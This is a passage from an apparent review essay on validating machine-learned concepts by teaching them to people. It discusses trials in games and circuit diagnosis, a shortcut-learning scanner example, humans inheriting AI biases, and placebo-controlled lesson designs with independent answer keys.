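| Can win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better ($p=0.028$) |
| Can win in three moves | Make one pair, so that after the opponent blocks it you can win in two | Worse ($p=0.005$) |

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. A strict correction for testing three kinds of position would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harmful effect would remain significant. The three-move rule correctly describes winning moves, yet people did worse after studying it. A failed lesson is therefore weak evidence against a concept, because the concept may be too complicated for the people learning it.

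Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" to explain the results. They represent a rule as $n$ clauses, each with at most $j$ conditions, built from $m$ templates and $p$ basic ideas. The number of possible rules is then about

$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}.$$

In this game $m=4$, $p=2$ and $j=2$, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. There are about a thousand possible rules with two clauses, a million with four, and 34 billion with seven, the length of the three-move rule. From participants' written answers, the researchers estimated that the online group could handle two clauses and a group of students could handle four. A rule also has to save effort, and the one-move rule did not, because people would check for a completed line anyway. The explanation is plausible, but these clause limits came from the same trials they are meant to explain, so they need testing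 on new people and new games.

People may also improve without learning the concept as the machine expressed it. Among 30 online participants who explained their choices in writing, those taught the two-move rule described it well in 2 of 37 answers, compared with 1 of 33 for those who studied alone.

Some failed lessons might succeed with better teaching. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) reports that people learned better when simpler concepts came before harder ones, and that this order led them to rediscover divide-and-conquer strategies.

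Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate the teaching by having language models write the explanations. The lesson was about finding a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. If a test splits the possible faults into two groups, and the smaller group holds a share $p$ of them, the test is expected to give

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

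bits of information. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit, while one that splits them one and seven gives 0.54. The score came from this formula, so the answer key did not depend on the language models.

The analysis covered 144 people, of whom 40 studied alone, 62 received the machine-written explanations and 42 received short explanations by experts. Afterwards they chose tests for circuits and places to measure pressure in blocked water pipes, and searched ordered lists. How people had studied made no significant difference to any of the three tasks. A trial with groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who did best at the start, only the experts' explanations helped with circuits.

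Three language models had graded the explanations beforehand. They rated the machine-written ones above the hand-made templates that had helped people in earlier studies. They also gave high scores to some explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit, a serious error that the researchers caught before the trial. These models are out of date, and newer ones may write and grade explanations better, but the result shows why a machine's grade can't replace a test of what people learn.

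### Lessons scored by the teacher

A different kind of test uses the machine's own answers as the key. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should hold a conversation with a person, keep track of what the person knows, and use this to help the person understand the model. To measure learning, researchers would show the person a new input $x$, and perhaps the model's output $y$, and ask whether some concept applies. They would compare the person's answer $\hat c$ with

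$$c=f(x,y),$$

where the machine determines $f$. For a chess concept, the person would have to predict whether it applies to a new position.

Asking a person to predict a model's ratings after a lesson is a good test of whether they understand the model, because the lesson is about the model's behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a person learns that a model prefers answers in flowery language. That person could predict the model's ratings well and still know nothing about what makes an answer good. Researchers are reasoning in a circle if they treat the person's score on this test as evidence that the concept is true.

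When researchers can't obtain the machine's answers, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring success at a real task, such as a rise in a chess player's rating. For validating a concept, this test should be the first choice. They also suggest using language models in place of human learners while developing a method. That would be fast and cheap, but machines would then do the teaching, the learning and the testing. Asking the model to explain its mistakes may not help either, since Kim and colleagues say that models lack information about why they behave as they do.

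Suppose a model learns to diagnose a disease from scans, and half the patients have the disease. The hospital has two scanners. The older one leaves a faint grain on its scans, and staff use it for 90% of the patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't. The model labels grainy scans as diseased and the rest as healthy, and so diagnoses 90% of patients correctly. A researcher mistakes the grain for a change in the tissue and teaches medical students to look for it. The students then agree with the model on 90% of new scans. Later, the hospital replaces both scanners with a new one that leaves a similar grain on half of all scans, whether or not the patient has the disease.

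If the students agree with the model in a share $a$ of cases, the model is right in a share $m$, and the students' departures from it are unrelated to whether it is right, then their accuracy on patients is

$$q=am+(1-a)(1-m).$$

| | Old scanners | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right about patients | 90% | 50% |
| Students agree with the model | 90% | 90% |
| Students are right about patients | 82% | 50% |
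| Students would be right by guessing | 50% | 50% |

With the new scanner, the students are no more accurate than they would be without the lesson. Raising their agreement with the model to 100% would not help, because $q$ is 0.5 whenever $m$ is 0.5. Checking their answers against patients' true diagnoses at the old hospital would not have exposed the problem, because a score of 82% looks like success. Researchers need both an independent answer key and cases in which the shortcut and the disease no longer occur together.

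People pick up machines' mistakes. In Vicente and Matute (2023), *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants learned to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI then advised some of them, correctly on 50 of 60 samples and wrongly on the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. After the researchers switched it off, people who had used it misclassified 18% of such samples, while people who had never had it misclassified 5%. In the next experiment the figures were 33% and 7%. The error also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which the AI had given no advice.

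These participants already knew the correct rule, and in the last experiment 81% noticed that the AI made mistakes. If the original 60 samples had been graded against the AI's answers, someone who followed the correct rule perfectly would have scored 83%, and someone who copied every mistake would have scored 100%.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings reduced the problem but did not remove it. It also cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, apparently because the clinicians had guessed its criteria. Diagnoses by doctors who have used a model may therefore not be an independent check on a lesson based on that model.

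### A trial with a placebo concept

Suppose researchers think a network has found a new sign of dementia in brain scans. They could test the sign with a lesson by randomly assigning doctors to three groups. One would learn the sign, one would learn a placebo concept, and one would study only examples. All three would practise on the same scans and see the same diagnoses.

The placebo would be a false sign that sounds as plausible as the real one, such as a texture elsewhere in the brain that has no relation to the disease. It should be just as easy to see, and the two lessons should match in length, number of pictures and the teacher's enthusiasm. Ideally, the teacher would not know which sign was real. Researchers could draw the placebo from a copy of the network trained on shuffled diagnoses, then run a small pilot to check that people find the two signs equally easy to spot.

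The group that studies only examples is necessary because a placebo concept might distract doctors from useful patterns in the practice scans, which would make even a useless sign look good by comparison. If the doctors who learned the real sign did better than both other groups, the content of the lesson would explain the difference. If both taught groups improved equally, the lessons probably made them look more carefully. If no group did better than another, the sign might be useless or merely too hard to learn.

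The test scans should come from new patients at hospitals with different scanners. The answer key could be later diagnoses by doctors who had never used the network. If doctors' scores vary with a standard deviation $s$ of 15 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ of 10 points, each group needs about

$$n=2\left(\frac{2.8s}{d}\right)^2\approx 35$$

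doctors. The retina lesson had new cases and an independent key but no control group, while the grandmaster study used AlphaZero's moves as its key.

### The same trial without an outcome check

Suppose a model finds what seems to be a new kind of unfairness in managers' decisions about their staff. Researchers can still randomly assign people to lessons, invent a placebo concept and test everyone on decisions from other companies. But no record lists which decisions were unfair, so the researchers have to choose something else to grade the answers against.

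| Source of the answers | What a high score would show | How the score could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model | People can learn the model's concept | People could learn a false concept just as well |
| Experts who have not seen the concept | People's judgments match the experts' | A sound new concept loses marks wherever the experts are wrong |
| Other people who had the same lesson separately | The lesson teaches a definite rule | Any clear rule would pass |
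| A later event, such as an employee resigning | The concept helps to predict that event | People resign for many reasons besides unfairness |

A placebo shows the weakness of the first key, which would mark each group by the rule it was taught. If both groups scored 90%, the scores would show only that the teaching worked. If the group taught the model's concept scored 90% and the placebo group scored 60%, people would have found the model's concept easier to learn. It might match something they already half notice, but a common prejudice would be easy to learn too.

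Resignations offer a better test because they don't depend on the model's labels or on an expert's opinion of the concept. If people taught the concept predicted resignations at new companies better than both the placebo group and the group that studied only examples, the concept would be useful for that purpose. An employer could accept that result, use the concept to guess who will leave, and still deny that the decisions were unfair.
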